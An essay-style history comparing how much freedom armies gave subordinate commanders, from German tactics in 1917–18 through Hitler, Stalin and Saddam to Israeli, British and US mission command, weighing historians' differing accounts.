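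The 3rd Bavarian Division joined the battle on 11 April. Its commander, General Karl von Wenninger, had been running a course on the new tactics, but he still ordered his men to dig a continuous front trench. When his subordinates protested that aircraft would find it and artillery would destroy it, he let them use shell holes instead. The division lost little more than a third as many men as it had on the Somme, and Wenninger admitted that his subordinates had been right. His army group then proposed that the whole army fight in this more fluid way. A neighbouring army group replied that Wenninger had fought in the open only because the Germans had just lost their trenches, and that copying him would have cost it two vital positions.

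By the autumn the British were making shorter advances and stopping before the main German reserves could catch them in the open. Allied barrages had also grown so deep that troops counterattacking from the rear arrived late and suffered heavy losses. The Germans tried putting more men back in the front line, but this only raised their losses. The freedom to choose when to counterattack helped local commanders less because they no longer had a good time to do it.

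### Courses, reports and binding manuals

The high command tried to make independent commanders act alike. From February 1917 it sent divisional and brigade officers on week-long courses with demonstrations by real troops, and 500 to 600 officers may have attended by mid-April. Students could criticise the tactics, and instructors revised the course as they learned more. But the training spread unevenly, and one division was still issuing orders based on the old tactics less than two weeks before the British attacked it at Arras.

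The high command also kept control by dismissing commanders. In December 1916, two weeks after the manual appeared, a French attack at Verdun succeeded partly because German reserves were too far back, and the two commanders responsible lost their posts. Of the 18 corps commanders in the same job since 1914, 13 moved or lost their posts between August 1916 and April 1917. Cowan cannot tell whether the high command meant to remove opponents of the new tactics, but notes that the changes were convenient.

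During the Somme, units learned mainly from one another's after-action reports. These spread lessons quickly but often contradicted one another, and officers complained about the amount of paperwork. In June 1917 the high command took over most of the work of summarising and circulating them. It also declared its latest manual binding, although the army had traditionally treated doctrine as a guide to judgement. Cowan sees both steps as part of a growing desire for control from the top.

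Uniformity also had a practical use, because divisions moved constantly and met different rules in each new sector. A front battalion commander could more easily direct a battalion he had never met if both had learned the same methods. The "normal-tacticians" of the 1880s had wanted standard forms for a similar reason, but they wanted them to replace much of the junior officer's freedom.

### Storm battalions

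The army also experimented with ways to attack trenches. In March 1915 it formed a small assault unit of engineers, whose first attack failed. Captain Willy Rohr took over the unit in August. Before the war, German infantry had trained to advance in a broad line of riflemen. Rohr instead sent small groups forward one behind another and gave them a mixture of weapons. *Tanks and Storm Troopers* (Harvey, 2024) counts six machine guns, four grenade throwers and six flamethrowers in his unit by September 1915. Rohr's men practised with live ammunition, and some were hurt.

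Neighbouring units were impressed and asked for lessons, so Rohr began a one-week course in December 1915. Although Falkenhayn favoured tight control, in May 1916 he told the armies in the west to send junior leaders to train with Rohr for a fortnight. On 23 October the high command ordered instruction in Rohr's methods throughout the army. By the start of 1917 the army had 16 storm battalions, which taught other troops and carried out difficult attacks.

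A storm battalion usually fought in separate parts, each often commanded by a lieutenant. The local regimental or battalion commander generally decided when to send them in, though sometimes a company commander did, and none of them had to ask a headquarters beyond artillery range. The battalion's mix of weapons made this possible, because a lieutenant with his own mortars and flamethrowers could deal with a machine-gun post without competing for guns that a higher headquarters shared among several units.

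Harvey and Lupfer disagree about where storm troops fought in an attack. Harvey describes specialists who attacked key points or came forward when an advance stalled, and denies that they were spearheads. In Lupfer's account, ordinary infantry went first to find the enemy's positions, and storm companies followed about 250 metres behind to push through the gaps. Both could be right, since the battalions differed in organisation and ordinary divisions formed their own storm units.

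### March 1918

In January 1918 the high command issued a manual for the attack, again written largely by Geyer. Leading infantry were to go round strongpoints and keep moving, leaving the defenders to later units. Junior leaders had to find the gaps in the defence themselves, because nobody could mark them on a map beforehand.

Artillery planning, however, was centralised. Colonel Georg Bruchmüller, who planned the bombardment, gave each battery specific targets and a timetable. On 21 March nearly 6,000 guns fired a programme of seven phases in five hours. To keep the attack secret, they opened fire together without test shots, so gunners had to calculate their aim from maps, the weather and each gun's measured inaccuracies. One captain taught this method to about 6,000 officers and sergeants. Planners could centralise the work because they knew many of the targets in advance. Higher headquarters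 also kept control of the reserves to send them where the attack was succeeding, whereas in defence the front-line division commanded any reserves that reached it.

The Germans took about 140 square miles in 24 hours, compared with the 98 that the British and French had taken in 140 days on the Somme. Fog helped the attackers, and the British had copied the German defence in depth without retraining for it. But guns, supplies and reserves could not keep up, and the leading divisions fought on without relief until they were worn out. Georg Wetzell, Ludendorff's chief of operations, later blamed the failure partly on French reinforcements who arrived by lorry and German soldiers who stopped to loot food. He also complained that too many divisions had waited for permission to advance. Wetzell had his own planning to defend, but if he was right, some generals failed to use their initiative even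 though their lieutenants were doing so.

### Ludendorff takes decisions back

According to Boff, Ludendorff at first relaxed the tight control Falkenhayn had kept. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the army group on the Somme, recalled having "a free hand" there. But even before that battle ended, Ludendorff was intervening in low-level tactics. After the defeat at Arras, officers became afraid to tell him the truth. Bad information led him to make worse decisions, and the resulting failures made his officers still less honest. Eventually he was telling front-line divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries. Boff blames Ludendorff's temperament and exhaustion, and also the Kaiser, whose erratic behaviour left every general unsure of his job. Boff accepts that mission command may have worked for platoons and companies, but calls it a fiction for divisions and above.

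Cowan (2023), in *Principles*, gives less personal reasons: commanders distrusted their subordinates and feared risk, battles grew more complicated, men and equipment ran short, and communications were good. Telephone lines kept breaking, but mostly near the front. Beyond the reach of the guns, Ludendorff used the telephone constantly. Rupprecht's chief of staff, who generally admired Ludendorff, admitted that his calls sometimes became interference. General Otto von Moser, a divisional commander, complained that staff officers misused the telephone "behind the backs of the commanders".

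The time reports took to arrive can explain why authority moved to lower-ranking officers at the front but to higher-ranking ones behind it. The high command could reach a division in minutes, while a division might wait hours for news of its front battalion. Boff's account complicates this explanation, because a report that arrived quickly by telephone could still be dishonest if the officer making it was afraid. Ludendorff probably trusted his picture of the battle more than he should have.

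Sometimes senior commanders controlled too little. In 1917 the Germans suffered heavy local defeats at Messines in June, Verdun in August and Malmaison in October. Before each attack, the army group considered withdrawing, but it gave way when local commanders objected, partly for practical reasons and partly out of attachment to their positions. At Messines the British then set off about 500 tons of explosives under the German line. Cowan concludes that mission command could become "weakness of command". These cases do not fit Boff's claim that micro-management was the rule. They also reverse the usual argument for delegation, because the local commanders knew the ground best but were too attached to it to give it up.

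### Why historians disagree

Lupfer's account is much more favourable. He describes Ludendorff as seeking ideas from below and tolerating dissent, and small units as having real freedom. He relies largely on published memoirs, a British study by Graeme Wynne and translations of the manuals. He warns that memoirs should be read with caution, but still quotes Ludendorff and his colleagues at length. He used the March 1917 edition of the defensive manual, which the British had captured and translated. Cowan located a copy of the December edition, which even Germany's official historians had lacked, and found by comparing the two that the decision to withdraw had moved up the chain of command.

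Cowan works from German archives, including divisions' after-battle reports, and Lee, in a review of his book, also notes his extensive use of private diaries. Such records show how generals argued at the time better than memoirs do, though they show less about what lieutenants did in battle. Boff's article is short and gives no references, but he has written a book about the war of Rupprecht, one of the commanders whose freedom Ludendorff took away.

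Martin Samuels, whose eight styles of command appeared earlier, also judged the Germans favourably in *Command or Control?* (1995). He compared German and British doctrine, training and battles, including the first day of the Somme. He argued that the Germans expected battle to be chaotic and trained junior leaders to cope, while the British tried to impose order from above. But he measured the Germans against the British, and they could have delegated more than the British while still falling well short of their own ideal. Lupfer and Samuels are most persuasive about small units, and Cowan and Boff about generals.

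### The British comparison

Harvey supports Samuels with the example of tanks. At a London conference in March 1917, British and French officers decided that corps should control tanks before an attack and divisions during it. When a strongpoint stopped the infantry, news had to travel miles back to divisional headquarters, and Harvey suggests that hours might pass before the tanks arrived. He thinks senior British officers did not trust men commissioned since 1914 to judge for themselves. Yet the British promoted such men much more freely than the Germans did. At least 60 British battalions had commanders who were civilians without military experience in July 1914, while few junior German officers rose more than one rank during the war.

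Harvey probably underrates how much the British improved. He himself notes Boff's (2012) finding that British divisions used a variety of tactics in the last hundred days of the war. Lupfer, who does not admire British generals, accepts that by August 1918 they were combining short bombardments with tanks and aircraft in well-run attacks. The victory is still weak evidence for the British way of command, because the Allies had far more men and weapons and the Germans had used up their best assault divisions that spring.

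## The German, Soviet and Iraqi armies under dictators, 1939–1988

Ludendorff took decisions away from his generals because he doubted their judgement. A dictator may also fear that his generals will overthrow him, since an officer who can move troops without asking permission could use them in a coup. Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein all distrusted their officers, but they reacted differently when they faced defeat. In the autumn of 1942, within a few weeks of each other, Stalin gave his commanders more authority while Hitler took authority away from his. Saddam kept tight control through nearly six years of war with Iran, then relaxed it for part of his army.

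### Sedan, May 1940

German panzer generals began the war with much of the freedom their Prussian predecessors had enjoyed. In the attack on France, General Heinz Guderian's corps of three panzer divisions had to cross the river Meuse at Sedan. According to Lythgoe, the corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing thoroughly before the campaign, and when it arrived on 12 May Guderian's chief of staff issued a detailed written order. The 1st Panzer Division's order included a chart that matched supporting fire to each stage of the attack. The crossing began the next afternoon. The 1st Panzer Division got several kilometres beyond the river, but the French held up the divisions on either side.

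That night its commander, General Friedrich Kirchner, pushed on without orders. This fitted Guderian's intent that armoured troops who had broken out should have "the green light to the very end of the road". But it left him holding a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. In the morning German scouts reported French tanks gathering to attack him. Guderian, who was forward with the division, raced back to the river and told his staff to rush a tank regiment across. The regiment reached a ridge near Bulson just before the French did, and the Germans drove off the counterattack from there. Kirchner's risky advance succeeded because his superior was close enough to see the danger and had tanks within reach.

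### Hitler takes control

In December 1941 the Red Army counterattacked outside Moscow. Hitler ordered his troops to hold their ground and made himself commander-in-chief of the army. Even then he could not control everything. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Stahel notes that Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, who commanded the army group facing Moscow, sometimes enforced Hitler's order rigidly and sometimes allowed retreats on his own authority to avert disasters.

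The army survived the winter, but by the following September Hitler distrusted almost all his generals. *The Change Of Seasons*, a chapter in the US Army's official history of the campaign, describes how he dismissed General Franz Halder, the chief of the Army General Staff, on 24 September 1942 and told him that the staff needed "fanatical faith in the Idea". Hitler stopped eating with his military circle, had a stenographer take down every conversation with his generals, and put his own adjutant in charge of officers' careers. Meanwhile, the army's planners expected it to be 800,000 soldiers, or 18 per cent, under strength by November. Hitler had no practical answer to the shortage, so he treated it as a question of leadership and will.

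On 14 October Hitler turned the previous winter's emergency measure into doctrine. Operations Order No. 1 required three of the four army groups to hold their winter positions under all circumstances. Encircled troops were to fight where they stood until help came, and every commander answered to him personally for carrying this out. A supplement extended the rule to squad leaders. In 1917 a German battalion commander could give ground during a battle as long as he retook it, but Hitler now banned evasive movements altogether.

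Hitler sometimes judged the enemy better than his experts did. From mid-August he worried that the Soviets would attack across the river Don, west of Stalingrad. On 31 October the army's intelligence branch for the east still expected only a local effort there. On 2 November, after seeing photographs of new bridges, Hitler ordered three divisions to the area from the Channel coast, but they could not arrive before December. The Soviets attacked on 19 November. Their plan depended on the German Sixth Army continuing its assault on Stalingrad, because a pause would have let it pull troops out to form a reserve. Hitler had publicly vowed to take the city, so the assault continued, although the staffs on the spot were worried by 12 November. He left no commander in the area free to prepare for the attack he had foreseen.

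### Sigg's three divisions

Hitler's orders only partly explain why junior officers had so little freedom. Marco Sigg compared German doctrine with practice in three divisions of the Second World War and found that their junior leaders rarely acted without consulting a superior. He gives two reasons: radio let commanders follow events closely, and commanders led from the front, where they could direct subordinates in person. This matches the earlier illustration of what happens when communications improve. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army gave a rule of thumb that the proper ratio was 5 per cent deviation from orders to 95 per cent adherence, which is far from the popular image of German lieutenants making their own plans.

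The divisions Sigg studied fought mainly on the defensive in the east in 1942 and 1943, when Hitler was forbidding withdrawals, so it is hard to separate the effect of radio from that of his orders. Casualties probably mattered too. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, the 20th Panzer Division reported that it had lost half the officers in its infantry brigades. Their replacements had less training, so superiors had more reason to direct them closely.

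Sigg found that senior commanders had the opposite fault of insisting on their own plans even when these contradicted the purpose of their orders. He blames ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher headquarters and a constant tendency to overrate what an attack could achieve. According to Stahel, some justified this by claiming to be following orders "to destroy the enemy". Sigg suspects that a special cavalry or tank mentality contributed. Stahel, who has studied four panzer generals, thinks the whole army had an aggressive culture, though it was stronger in some branches. Panzer generals competed for scarce resources and attacked one another in their reports.

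Hitler therefore had some reason to distrust his generals, even before officers tried to kill him in July 1944. But his order to stand fast also applied to squad leaders, who had little independence to abuse.

### Stalin and the commissars

Stalin had killed or dismissed thousands of officers in the purge of 1937–38. He also used political commissars, party officials who served alongside military commanders. TIME reported in October 1942 that they checked officers' loyalty, kept up morale, ran study classes and helped to make tactical decisions. Stalin had abolished them in 1940, but he brought them back in July 1941, less than a month after Germany invaded, to watch his officers more closely.

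By the summer of 1942 the Germans occupied land where almost 40 per cent of the Soviet population had lived. Stalin had called for Germany's total defeat that year, and the failed offensives of the winter and spring had been his idea. On 28 July he issued Order No. 227, known by its slogan "Not a step back". Under the order, commanders who retreated without permission faced a court martial, and the army formed penal units and placed blocking detachments behind unreliable divisions to stop men who fled.

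At the same time Stalin began to raise the standing of professional officers. The day after the order, the Soviet state created three medals for officers only, named after past Russian commanders. Later that summer *Pravda* published a play in which a capable young general replaces an old one who has surrounded himself with yes-men. The playwright said Stalin had given him the general idea for the plot. In August Stalin made General Georgy Zhukov deputy supreme commander, and from then on he consulted Zhukov and General Alexander Vasilevsky, the chief of the General Staff, on major decisions. In September the two men proposed Operation Uranus, the encirclement of the German army at Stalingrad. After some discussion, Stalin wrote "Approved" on the map they had both signed.

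The official history quotes an exchange from General Konstantin Rokossovsky's memoirs that shows Stalin now expected his generals to speak up. A general whom Stalin had just dismissed complained that a representative from headquarters had overridden him and contradicted his orders. Stalin asked whether he had had a telephone and why he had not used it to report this. The general replied that he had not dared to complain, and Stalin said that was why he had been punished. Rokossovsky took this as a lesson for new commanders, though a general who had lived through the purge had good reason to hesitate before calling.

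On 9 October the Soviet state abolished the commissars and gave each commander sole responsibility for his unit. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) gives the official explanation that the commissar system had grown out of distrust of former tsarist officers in the Civil War, and that a new generation had since proved its loyalty and competence in battle. According to the US official history, the decree did not attribute any harm to the commissars, but the full text warns that keeping them could become "a drag" on the running of the army. The army was also short of officers, and the decree allowed it to give former commissars commands of their own.

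The party stayed in the army. Each commander now had a deputy for political affairs, who was under his orders in military matters but could report on him through a separate channel. Political members also kept their seats on the councils that ran the headquarters of armies and fronts (the Soviet term for army groups). Party membership in the forces rose from 654,000 in January 1941 to 1.9 million two years later. Commanders no longer had to consult a commissar before acting, a requirement that had slowed decisions, but Stalin had kept a way to hear about disloyalty afterwards.

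Stalin also gave much more freedom to Zhukov and Vasilevsky than to the generals below them. To keep Operation Uranus secret, the two men told the front commanders nothing about it until mid-October and forbade them to start their own planning before November. When field commanders refused to give up their usual probing attacks before an offensive, Zhukov and Vasilevsky limited these attacks to battalion size.

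The victory at Stalingrad is weak evidence that the October decree made the army fight better. Zhukov and Vasilevsky had come up with the plan before the decree. The Soviets also had about twice as many troops as the enemy in that sector, and nearly half of the enemy soldiers were Romanians. Zhukov's other offensive that November, near Rzhev, failed under the same rules, even though there were more Soviet troops in that sector than at Stalingrad.

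### Coup-proofing in Iraq

Iraq's army launched its first coup in 1936 and six more by 1941. Officers overthrew the monarchy in 1958, and further coups in 1963 and 1968 eventually brought Saddam's Ba'ath party to power. One of his generals remembered him comparing the army to "a pet tiger". Saddam protected himself from the army by building rival forces. The Popular Army, a party militia, had 250,000 members by 1980, slightly more than the regular forces. The Republican Guard, which protected the regime, reported directly to him.

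The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2011) argues in *Explaining Military Effectiveness* that the form of a ruler's interference in his army matters more than the amount. She compares four practices: promotions, training, command arrangements and the management of information. A ruler who wants to win battles promotes capable officers, trains large units together, lets field commanders make decisions and encourages them to share what they know. These practices also make a coup easier, because plotters need able leaders, trained troops, authority to move them and contact with other units. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge therefore expects regimes that face serious coup threats to waste much of their military strength.

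Saddam's army fits this description well. In one meeting in 1980, a divisional commander told him that a good officer had missed promotion only because he was not a party member. Few officers trained abroad, because Saddam feared they would pick up communist ideas in the Soviet Union. Bharadvaj and Woods (2022), in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them*, report that Saddam even specified the size of individual trenches. He allowed troops to retreat only if the enemy outnumbered them by a set ratio, and he later stationed a Punishment Corps behind the front to enforce this rule.

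Saddam also discouraged the army and the air force from working together, in case they planned a coup. During the battle for the southern marshes in 1984, Iranian troops built a pontoon bridge 17 kilometres long, and Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop them. Reports from the ground passed through so many political offices that they reached the air force too late. Commanders also concealed their losses, because they would rather go without reinforcements than risk execution. Senior officers later said they often learned what was happening from the news media before they heard it from their own subordinates.

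### Faw and the Republican Guard

The first crisis changed little. By the middle of 1982 Iran had recovered most of the land Iraq had seized and was invading Iraq. Talmadge thinks Saddam had as many as 300 senior officers executed at about this time. Saddam also began to promote some officers who had fought well. *Project 1946* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2010), which draws on interviews with five Iraqi generals, describes a slow turn towards professional officers from 1982. The army began to hold conferences after each major battle to discuss its lessons, and by 1984 Saddam had agreed that nobody could command a brigade without attending the staff college.

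In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's only outlet to the Gulf. Most of the Popular Army division guarding it abandoned their positions within two days. Woods and colleagues report that the head of military intelligence had held back signs of the attack because his superior did not believe that Iran wanted Faw. Even after the landing, leaders in Baghdad expected the main attack elsewhere, perhaps partly because local commanders were afraid to report their losses. Iraq counterattacked for a month with tanks, aircraft and chemical weapons, suffered 8,000 to 10,000 casualties and failed to retake the peninsula. Some Republican Guard units lost 30 per cent of their men.

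In meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, the generals persuaded Saddam to let them plan an offensive war. They argued that Iraq could not win by holding its defences, and that Saddam could not run a weeks-long campaign from the palace. He made most of the resulting changes in the Republican Guard, which grew from two brigades early in the war to more than two dozen by 1988.

| Practice | Most of the army in 1980 | The Republican Guard after 1986 |
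|---|---|---|
| Promotions | Party loyalty and family ties came first | Battlefield record counted for more, and some incompetent relatives lost their posts |
| Training | Saddam restricted it | Units exercised from squad to corps level, using full-size copies of Iranian positions |
| Command | Baghdad decided, and officers changed posts often | Field commanders directed battles, and the constant rotation stopped |
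| Information | Officers feared to report losses or talk to other services | Intelligence reached the front faster, and the services could plan together |

A few regular armoured and mechanised divisions also got better training, and the army recalled many of its political officers. The rest of the army changed much less. Saddam kept the Guard separate from the regular army and followed its training closely. He also created a Special Republican Guard, drawn mainly from the Guard's original members, to protect him in Baghdad. This let the expanded Guard fight at the front without leaving the capital unprotected.

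In 1988 the Guard led repeated Iraqi attacks. In about six months Iraq recovered almost all the territory it had lost in the previous five years, including Faw. Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer on terms much like those it had rejected in 1982.

Talmadge's best evidence is that the Guard improved far more than the regular army during the war, while Iraq's wealth, population, culture and type of government stayed much the same. But the comparison is imperfect, because Saddam also gave the Guard new equipment, better pay and the best officers from other units. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from giving the Guard's commanders more latitude. Talmadge cites the analyst Kenneth Pollack, who found that the Iraqis heavily scripted both the exercises and the attacks that followed. Generals also urged junior commanders to react faster, but rehearsal may have mattered at least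 as much as the freedom to improvise.

Other researchers give Iraq's army less credit. Woods and colleagues accept that it had become more professional by 1987 but think it won largely because Iran refused to learn. Iran's leaders distrusted the officers they had inherited from the Shah and kept sending lightly armed volunteers against tanks and artillery. Bharadvaj and Woods, writing twelve years after that study, attribute Iraq's survival more to foreign support than to professionalism. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also produced the interviews, concluded that professionalism was rare in both armies and that both leaders judged their troops partly by how many casualties they took. Iraq also had far more weapons and was reading Iranian radio messages. These advantages help explain why Iran lost, but Iraq had many of them for years before its army could attack successfully.

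### Why Saddam changed his mind

*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) argues that Saddam adopted the new policies because he had come to see Iran as a greater threat to his rule than his own officers, and so wanted an army that could fight. But Iran's leaders had openly demanded his removal since the early 1980s, and Iranian troops had been on Iraqi soil since 1982, when the war was going worst for him. If the danger alone had been enough, he should have changed course four years earlier. Talmadge can reply that Saddam responded to the danger as he perceived it, but historians then need evidence of his fears other than the policies those fears are meant to explain.

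Recordings of Saddam's meetings suggest that he also had to learn what makes an army effective. Talmadge herself thinks he entered the war believing Iraq could win if it bought the right weapons. In 1986 his defence minister was still explaining to him that two weeks was not enough to train a soldier. In March 1987 a commander who wanted three or four months to train his troops asked Saddam's permission to explain why.

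Iran's clerics feared counter-revolution more than they feared Iraq, and one of their slogans was "Revolution Before Victory". That fear explains why they weakened the regular army, but not why they gave no better training to the Revolutionary Guards, whom they trusted politically. They saw little need for professional skill because they had credited these volunteers with Iran's early victories, which Talmadge attributes mainly to the regular army.

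A dictator's choice therefore depends on how great the danger is and how much he thinks freer generals would reduce it. Suppose he sees a 40 per cent chance that defeat will end his rule. He believes that freer generals would cut this to 30 per cent but add 15 points to the chance of a coup, so he keeps control. If a separate palace guard reduces the added risk to 5 points, he should give his generals more freedom. But if he believes that willpower or religious zeal wins battles, he may think that freer generals would reduce the danger by only 2 points, and he will then keep control even when defeat looks almost certain.

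Saddam's generals persuaded him that giving them more freedom would help, and the Special Republican Guard made that freedom less dangerous to him. More than a year of fighting had shown Stalin which officers were loyal, and political deputies could warn him about the rest. Hitler was in as much danger as either of them by late 1942, but he blamed his defeats on weak will and disobedient generals, so he thought giving them more freedom would make things worse.

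When a war ends, a ruler no longer needs freer generals to protect him from defeat, but they can still overthrow him. In 1946 Stalin sent Zhukov, by then the most famous Soviet commander, to run a provincial military district. Saddam removed much of the Guard's top leadership as soon as the fighting stopped in 1988. One Iraqi general recalled that heroes who had survived the war lost their posts because Saddam "accused them of something or another". Talmadge links Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to the return of the old practices. The US-led forces in those wars were also far stronger than Iran's, so even the Guard of 1988 would probably have lost.

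## Israel, Britain and the United States since 1956

Israel, Britain and the United States had little reason to fear a coup, so they could give their officers more latitude. All three borrowed from the German army. Israel did so first because hostile states surrounded it and it was too narrow to absorb an invasion. In the 1950s its generals wanted to fight short wars of movement on enemy territory, and they found a method in German doctrine.

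### Sinai, 1956 and 1967

The Israeli army had little practice in handling large units. According to RUSI's *Learning Without Reference*, it first tried to operate whole brigades towards the end of the 1948 war. When it invaded the Sinai in October 1956, it gave its brigades little more than a mission and the commander's intent, and they fought almost independently. Lythgoe calls the results middling. Some brigades succeeded and others failed. They did not support one another, and Israeli troops often fired on their own side.

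Israel still overran the Sinai in eight days, with 231 soldiers killed. Defence-in-Depth's *Suez Sixty Years On* (2016) partly credits the army's emphasis on initiative and audacity. The friendly fire also had causes other than loose command. General Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, had caused confusion by delaying mobilisation to achieve surprise. TIME's *Books*, a review of his campaign diary, reports that Israeli gunners fired on Israeli tanks because the tanks had no markings.

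Israeli commanders nevertheless decided that the brigades had been too independent. In 1967 divisional commanders made sure that their brigades supported one another, and a higher headquarters coordinated the divisions. Within this tighter system, two generals fought very differently, and both succeeded. Israel Tal's division broke through along the Mediterranean coast towards El Arish. His intelligence was faulty and he had to improvise, so the battle only vaguely resembled his plan. Ariel Sharon's division made a tightly controlled set-piece attack on the Egyptian strongpoint at Umm-Qatef.

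The earlier illustration helps to explain why. A fortified position stays where it is, so a plan to attack it goes out of date slowly (V is small), and the attack fails if units arrive at different times (C is large). Tal's situation kept changing, so waiting for a new plan would have done more harm. The victory is weaker evidence about command, because Israel had other advantages. Gawrych points out in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that Israel's air force destroyed the opposing air forces on the first day, and that its senior commanders knew the Arab armies' plans and positions intimately.

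### October 1973

Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, planned a counterattack for 8 October, in which Avraham Adan's division would strike from north to south along the Egyptian bridgeheads. Only Elazar was to decide whether to cross the canal. Shortly after midnight Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, changed the plan for no apparent reason. He told Adan to approach the Israeli strongpoints on the canal and prepare to cross.

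In the morning Gonen asked Elazar for permission to cross, passing on the good news from the front and ignoring or playing down the bad. Elazar was in a cabinet meeting. He dealt with Gonen through an assistant, with at least five interruptions in about an hour, and approved the crossing without speaking to him. By then Adan's leading brigade had only two battalions of 25 tanks each, with no air cover or artillery. One battalion had to withdraw for fuel and ammunition, so the other made the division's attack alone. The Egyptians destroyed 18 of its tanks within minutes. The division lost another 18 in a second attack that afternoon, and by evening it had about 100 of its original 183 tanks. Elazar had kept the most important decision for himself, but he based it on Gonen's selective reports.

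Sharon, who commanded a reserve division, caused the opposite problem. On 8 October he refused an order to lend Adan a battalion to protect his flank. The next day, although Elazar wanted to avoid battles of attrition, Sharon launched several counterattacks and lost about 50 tanks for almost no gain. Elazar was furious, but he left Sharon, an inventive general with connections in the opposition party, in his post. Elazar put a former chief of staff, Haim Bar-Lev, in charge of the front and kept Gonen as Bar-Lev's deputy. Gonen's position had been weak from the start because Adan and Sharon had both once been his superiors.

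*Mission Command in the Yom Kippur War* (Tillman, 2021) presents Sharon as a model of mission command. Sharon's division led the crossing of the canal on the night of 15 October. His superiors then repeatedly ordered him to send troops back to widen the corridor on the eastern bank. He refused, and went over their heads to Dayan, by now defence minister, who backed him. When Dayan later tried to slow him down, Sharon ignored him. Tillman calls this "disciplined initiative", but an officer who obeys whichever superior agrees with him is following his own intent rather than his commanders'. Tillman also does not discuss the tanks Sharon lost on 9 October, and credits him with encircling the Egyptian Third Army, although the plan Gawrych describes gave that task to Adan.

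Analysts called the Israeli system of those decades "optional control". *The rise and decline of 'optional control' in the IDF* (2017) traces its growth until the 1970s and its weakening in more recent campaigns. It attributes the weakening to changes in Israeli society, different kinds of operation, poor military education and new technology. According to Tillman, Israel officially adopted mission command only in 2006, when the practice was already in decline.

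### The US field manual of 1982

American officers studied the 1973 war closely because they expected to face similar weapons in Germany, where the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks than NATO. *Learning to Win when Fighting Outnumbered* (Alessi-Friedlander, 2016) examines how the war influenced the US Army's attitude to risk over the next nine years. In 1982 the Army published a new edition of its main field manual, *Operations*, which made initiative one of four basic principles.

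The US Army had two practical reasons to delegate. It was outnumbered and would lose a war of attrition against the Soviets, so it had to exploit brief openings, and an officer who saw one would rarely have time to ask permission. It also expected the Soviets to jam its radios and attack its headquarters, which would leave many units without orders. Unlike the Germans on the Somme, the Army was preparing for conditions it had not yet faced.

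The manual's principles also included synchronisation, which means combining the actions of different units and weapons at the right time and place. A battalion that seizes an unexpected opportunity may no longer be where the artillery plan requires it to be, and the manual left commanders to settle such conflicts.

Some American reformers learned about German methods from German veterans. In 1979 two former Wehrmacht generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, talked with the strategist John Boyd and the defence analyst Pierre Sprey. *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018) reports that the generals called the German soldier's freedom to take the initiative the key to the army's performance. They were praising their own army, and Sigg's later research on three German divisions found that junior leaders had much less freedom than this account suggests.

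### Britain in 1905 and 1989

The British Army faced the same threat in northern Germany with a smaller force. General Nigel Bagnall, who commanded there in the early 1980s and headed the Army from 1985 to 1988, wanted to replace a thin forward defence with a more mobile one that held back reserves for a counterattack. Commanders would have to move those reserves quickly as the battle changed, so detailed orders written in advance would be of little use. In 1989 the Army published *Design for Military Operations*, which made mission command part of its doctrine.

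*We Have Been Here Before* (Pugsley, 2011) argues that the British Army had held the same philosophy since 1905, though many British writers treat it as a revolution. After the Boer War, the Army's infantry manual of 1902 banned any "normal form" of attack or defence, while some German generals had campaigned for one. The regulations of 1905 let an officer depart from an order if he sincerely believed that his superior, had he been present, would have told him to. If circumstances clearly required him to depart from the order and he didn't, he was responsible for the consequences. The German regulations of 1906 imposed a very similar duty.

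Pugsley therefore has a good case that the words were old, but the historian Gary Sheffield thinks that the British Army ignored its earlier doctrine more often than it followed it. The centralised control of British tanks in 1917 suggests that Sheffield is right about at least part of the First World War.

### Longer orders and live video

A British study of command during the 2003 invasion of Iraq found that orders were more detailed than they had been twenty years earlier, even though the Army had adopted mission command in between and told commanders to write simpler orders. Detail is an imperfect measure of control. A long order may explain supply routes, legal limits and arrangements with allies, and still leave a battalion commander free to choose his method. But he may feel bound by every extra instruction, and he loses planning time while his superiors write it.

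*The Erosion of Mission Command Leadership in the 21st Century* (Pecher, 2008) attributes the decline of mission command partly to peacekeeping and similar missions, in which politicians and journalists take an interest in small incidents. A corporal's mistake on such a mission can embarrass a government, so senior officers have more reason to supervise corporals. Pecher also blames habits within the armed forces.

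Technology has made that supervision easier. In 2009 the political scientist P. W. Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone, personally ordered a strike on a compound, and chose the size of the bomb. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that networks tempt a commander to direct subordinates' moves instead of coaching them. They think this damages trust and can cut out the levels of command in between. Singer gives a single anecdote, and Simonetti and Tripodi mostly argue from incentives, so neither shows how common the behaviour is. Later rules on approving air strikes have sometimes moved decisions up the chain of command and sometimes down.

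A drone camera shows a general a small area from above. It does not show what the captain heard from a villager that morning or how tired his men are. The earlier illustration implies that a general who could see everything the captain saw might be right to decide, but the camera reduces V only for whatever it is pointing at, and the general may think that V has fallen almost to zero. His attention is also limited, and while he chooses a bomb for one compound he neglects work that only a general can do.

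### McChrystal's task force in Iraq

General Stanley McChrystal had the same video but used it differently. In 2003 he took command of the US special operations task force hunting insurgents in Iraq. The force had trained for hostage rescues and occasional precise raids, and its units kept secrets from one another. According to *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018), the force's main enemy, al-Qaeda in Iraq, depended less on its top leaders than on the many middle managers who ran its bomb-making, finance and communications, so capturing a few leaders made little difference.

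The task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. McChrystal Group's *2014 PPI Annual Symposium* (2014), a presentation by the general's consulting firm, describes this as an increase from one raid every other night to ten every night.

In *Team of Teams* (2015), McChrystal recalls that subordinates used to wake him to approve strikes. He seldom knew more than the officers asking and usually accepted their recommendation, so his approval mostly added delay. He passed such decisions down and told his troops they could do whatever supported the mission, as long as it was not immoral or illegal.

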